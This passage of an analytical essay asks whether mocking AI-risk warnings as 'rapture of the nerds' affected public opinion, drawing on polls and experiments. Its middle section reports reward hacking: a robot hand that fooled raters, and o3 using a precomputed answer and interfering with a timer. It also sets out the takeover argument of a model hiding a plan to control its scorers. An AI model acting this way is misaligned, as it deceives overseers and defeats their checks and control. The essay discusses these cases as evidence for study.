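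If Yudkowsky were driven by the wish to escape death, it would make little sense for him to ask governments to halt AI for fifty years. He is in his late forties, so he would very probably die before any machine could help him. He has arranged for cryonic suspension, but that is a long shot. Torres could answer that Yudkowsky still wants paradise for later generations, as his remark about the stars suggests. That seems true, but MacLeod's character was sneering at people who wanted paradise for themselves, and Yudkowsky would be giving up his own chance at it so that others could reach it safely.

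Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures. His warning resembles Hal Lindsey's prophecies because it gives a short deadline for a total change in who rules the world. Torres applies the word "TESCREAList" to anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, so Christiano would probably count as one, since he has written for rationalists and effective altruists for years.

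Christiano's reason, however, is about how companies train AI. Developers reward a model when its work gets a high score from a person or a program. They want it to be helpful, but the grader can only reward what looks helpful. Where the two differ, training favours looking helpful, and a more capable model will find more of these gaps. He worries that models are learning to game the grading.

Checking this part doesn't require an opinion on religion. Christiano and his colleagues ran into the problem themselves in 2017, when people were judging video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only looked as if it was holding the object. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model found the answer the scoring software had already computed,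 submitted it, and interfered with the timer.

Several more steps separate cheating on a test from taking over the world. The usual argument is that a model trained to get high scores may eventually find that the surest way to get them is to control the people and computers that do the scoring, and that it will hide this plan until it can succeed. A sceptic can doubt that models will have such lasting aims, that they will be capable enough by 2029, or that nobody will catch them first. Researchers can at least partly investigate all of these doubts, but answering Christiano with "rapture of the nerds" raises none of them.

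In *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, Andy Masley (2026) concedes more than this to the critics. He says the case that AI threatens human extinction isn't scientific if that means making predictions people can test now, but neither are forecasts of a war with China, and governments still need those. The case would be unscientific in a worse way if it broke a known law of nature, as a perpetual motion machine would, but it doesn't. People can already test the first step of Christiano's argument, which is a little more than Masley asks for.

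### Which of the three charges survives?

People who use the phrase may mean that the future believers expect won't happen, that believers have bad reasons for expecting it, or that it would serve only people like them. The first claim has held up least well. In April 2025 Becker told Hendrix that people who say AGI is coming are simply wrong, and Grossman reports that Becker concludes in *More Everything Forever* that it is "at best a long, long way off". Even Jones, who admired the book, thought Becker too dismissive of language models. About 18 months after Becker spoke to Hendrix, models had exceeded the forecasts of nearly everyone whose predictions Benjamin Todd scored.

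Jones also noticed that the term AGI had become ambiguous. Ten years earlier, he thinks, it implied a conscious agent with its own motives, whereas Silicon Valley now often uses it to mean a machine that can do any economically productive work. Critics can fairly object when a company builds the second and claims to have built the first. But most of the warnings apply to the second as well, since a machine that could do all the work in a laboratory or an arms factory would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, or if nobody did, whether or not it was conscious.

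John Horgan, who quoted MacLeod's line against the Singularity in 2008, has since moved from the first charge towards the third. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls being the token sceptic at a gathering of believers in 2008, where he got a laugh by describing a drug trip in which he became a godlike computer. He now writes that it is "no longer enough to smirk". He still says that nobody has solved cancer or the nature of the mind, but ChatGPT surprised him, and some of the richest men in the world now hold some version of the belief and the American president listens to them.

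Other sceptics now accept that AI is powerful, or at least don't rest their case on denying it, but argue that it won't kill everyone. Steven Pinker, who once compared the Singularity to jet-packs, quarrelled publicly with Alexander in the autumn of 2026. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" and complained of personal attacks. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, replied at great length about intelligence, altruism and rationality, and criticised Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He also pointed out that 2027, the year *AI 2027* had presented as most likely, was about six weeks away. In that scenario the killing comes in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against its timetable but would not show that it was wrong about extinction.

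In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz says he used to believe in a sudden runaway until he tried to manufacture things. Suppliers ship the wrong part. Making a chip takes three months and barely involves people, so faster thinking wouldn't speed it up much. The word "cult" in his title adds nothing to the point about chips. His practical objections are good reasons to expect a slower takeover than the one in *AI 2027*, but a slow one would still be a takeover, and Hotz himself thinks machines will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

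The charge of bad motives is still fair against some individuals. It fits Ray Kurzweil, who at 77 was still saying that science is about to conquer death, much better than it fits Christiano. The charge of self-interest is stronger than it was in 1998, because the believers now include people who run enormous companies. It has also changed, since MacLeod's nerds wanted to save themselves and leave their neighbours behind, whereas critics now say that people who warn about AI benefit from giving the warning.

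One way to judge that is to ask what the person giving the warning has sacrificed. A chief executive who predicts catastrophe while raising money for a larger model invites the suspicion, and Coxon, who resigned, mostly escapes it. But a sacrifice shows only that a person is sincere. Harold Camping's followers turned down hundreds of dollars because of a belief that proved false.

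## Did the label change what the public thinks of AI risk?

The phrase "rapture of the nerds" probably didn't change public opinion of AI risk much. To show that it made people take the risk less seriously, someone would need evidence that many people came across the phrase, or at least the comparison with religion, and that they would have worried more about AI if they hadn't. No published study appears to provide either. The closest research is on how newspapers have covered AI, how people use religious language about it, and how they react to warnings.

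### How many people came across it?

By 2009 the phrase had spread well beyond science fiction, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often it appears in books, news or online searches.

Books would be the easiest to count and probably the least useful. Google's free Ngram Viewer plots how common a phrase is each year in a huge collection of scanned books. Google says that the tool ignores any phrase found in fewer than 40 books and that the collection excludes serials, so it would miss the magazines where "rapture of the nerds" mostly spread. After 2012, a count could also be too high because it would include books that merely mention Doctorow and Stross's novel by title. Counts of online searches would have the same problem.

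There is better evidence about the fear itself. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from a 30-year period and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark the hopes and concerns it expressed. Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009 and was optimistic two to three times as often as it was pessimistic. By the mid-2010s, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the machines had more than tripled since the 1980s. There were only 231 such mentions in the whole period, and each needed to be marked by only one of the three readers to count. But a program trained on the same data found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015.

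The fear became more common in the same years that the joke was spreading. This is some evidence against the idea that the joke suppressed the fear, but the fear might have grown faster without it.

The warning about AI and the religious comparison also reached some readers together. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 Times article about computer scientists who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". In the same article, Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher and the study's co-author, made his remark about technologists and the Rapture. A count of articles can't show whether readers remembered the warning or the comparison.

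### Religious language about AI

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of AI and religion, has studied how people joke about AI in religious terms. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected every tweet she could find that used the title phrase, which people say when an app has sent them good music, a large audience or a well-paid taxi fare. She found 181 between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. March 2018 had the most, after a Twitter executive reported hearing the phrase from his driver. Only seven tweets in the same period used "cursed by the algorithm".

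Singler says that the phrase is not common, and that showing a direct effect on wider conversation would take a much larger study. She was also studying jokes about recommendation software, not superintelligence. Her argument still suggests that a religious joke can have the opposite effect from the one its author intended. In earlier work on new religions, she found that parody can help a movement by getting more people to talk about it and making it seem established. The same may have happened with the Singularity, since even a joking heading like "The Rapture for Nerds" in *The American Interest* could introduce readers to the idea.

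A larger study suggests that ordinary people seldom think of AI in religious terms, and that those who do mostly don't mean it as mockery. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...", for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept 11,790 answers after discarding those that looked machine-written. About a tenth compared AI to a tool such as a calculator, and another tenth to a brain. Only 141 people, about 1%, compared it to a god, though that share rose over the period. These people tended to trust AI more and be more willing to use it.

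This is a correlation, and it concerns comparisons that people came up with themselves. Those comparisons also describe AI, whereas MacLeod's phrase is about the people who expect it, so someone could think of AI as godlike and still find those people ridiculous.

*Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025) separates religious words that outsiders apply to a movement, such as "cult" or "prophet", from religious language that people in the movement use themselves. There seems to be no similar study of AI yet. Such a study would count Émile Torres's "secular religion" as an outsider's label and Ray Kurzweil's "spiritual quest" as an insider's own words. If it covered the years since 1993, it could at least show whether the labels became more common before or after warnings about AI risk did.

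### What happens when people read a warning?

The best experiments on AI warnings test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, a claim that often accompanies the religious comparison. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

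People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not consistently worry less about present harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result was borderline after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

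This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. It also shows that by 2024, 26 years after *The Cassini Division*, an ordinary reader would take a soberly written warning about extinction at least somewhat seriously. But nobody in the experiments read a warning along with a jibe about it, so the results can't show how the jibe affects readers.

Some of the indifference to extinction warnings that believers blame on ridicule might have existed anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers think people avoid thinking about death, are bad at imagining exponential growth, and can't see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. Several of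 them work for campaign groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in the subject but no obvious reason to favour this answer.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Everyone would read the same warning from the same scientist. One group would then read a comment calling it the rapture of the nerds, another would read an equally rude comment that didn't mention religion ("pure hype"), and a third would read no comment. The researchers would ask how likely the danger seemed and how much people trusted the scientist, then ask again a month later. If the religious comment had as large an effect as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, about 250 people per group would probably be enough to detect it. The "pure hype" group matters most because it would separate the effect of the religious comparison from that of ordinary rudeness. Even a clear result would show only that the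 phrase can change minds, and wouldn't establish that it did so in 2008.

### Opinion in 2026

Americans are now wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC, a survey centre at the University of Chicago, conducted in late September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the poll, describes the loss of control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern.

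Other polls found similar results. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.

People who say AI is moving "too quickly" don't necessarily think it is likely to kill us, so their answer doesn't show that the joke failed. They may fear for their jobs, and about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. People can also want a safeguard without thinking a disaster is likely. Most people want the government to inspect nuclear power stations, including many who expect no accident.

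These polls also couldn't detect any effect the joke had. Suppose 5% of American adults have come across the phrase, which seems generous, and that it made them ten percentage points less likely to worry about AI. The national figure would then be only half a point lower. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so the phrase would have had to reach 29% of adults to shift the result by that much. The eight-point gap between Pew and YouGov, which may come largely from how they asked the question, is far larger than the phrase's likely effect.

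It is therefore about 90% likely that the phrase has shifted American opinion on AI by less than one percentage point in either direction. This estimate is based mainly on how few people can have heard the phrase. The wider comparison with religion has reached more people through newspapers and television, so it could have had a larger effect.

### Journalists, academics and funders

A joke that reaches few people can still matter if those people influence the field. In the early 2000s only a handful of researchers worked on the dangers of superhuman AI, and they depended on a few donors and sympathetic academics. If one editor turned down an article because the subject sounded like a cult, or one professor steered a student away from it, the field might have lost a year's work, and the loss would not show up in a poll. Many readers of Locus, IEEE Spectrum and the New York Times were in a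 position to make such decisions.

The experiments don't address this question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found a Cambridge centre for studying threats to humanity, describes professionals using labels of this kind in the press coverage of 2023 (*Big bang, low bar*, 2024). An editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later the Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics saying the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Price also recalls that by then the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing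 Street. The comparison with religion therefore can't have done much that year to stop governments from taking up the warnings.

Even Emma Hoes used a mocking label when she announced her results online, writing that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls this wording "beyond obnoxious" but accepts the finding, pointing out that any bias she had would have favored the opposite result. The episode suggests that academics can talk dismissively about an idea and still study it fairly.

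Academics also had other reasons for doubt. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, researchers mostly traced the dominant stories about AI to science fiction. One arts and humanities researcher said that books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark had "wonderful stories", but that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. Someone could object to vivid stories in this way without having heard the comparison with the Rapture.

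Singularity Utopia and the blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* both complain about what the joke did to the idea. Neither describes a grant, a job or a policy that anyone lost because of the joke, and neither does Price in his comments on the newspapers.

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The change is weak evidence of the label's influence, because the institute had just sold its name and annual conference to Singularity University, a business-education venture that Kurzweil had helped to start. The sale is enough to explain the new name. But the institute also wanted to be taken seriously by academics, who laughed at the word "singularity", and embarrassment may have made it more willing to give up the old name.

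The best evidence would come from people who considered working on AI risk around 2005 and decided against it because their colleagues would laugh. They have had little reason to write about it, but historians could interview them and read the letters in which funders and journal editors turned the subject down. On current evidence, it is perhaps 60% likely that the comparison with religion kept some researchers or donors away for several years. Young academics worry about their reputations, and the comparison was common in the circles where they would have heard of the Singularity. But they could also have stayed away because AI was still weak in 2005, when computers struggled even to recognise a cat in a picture.
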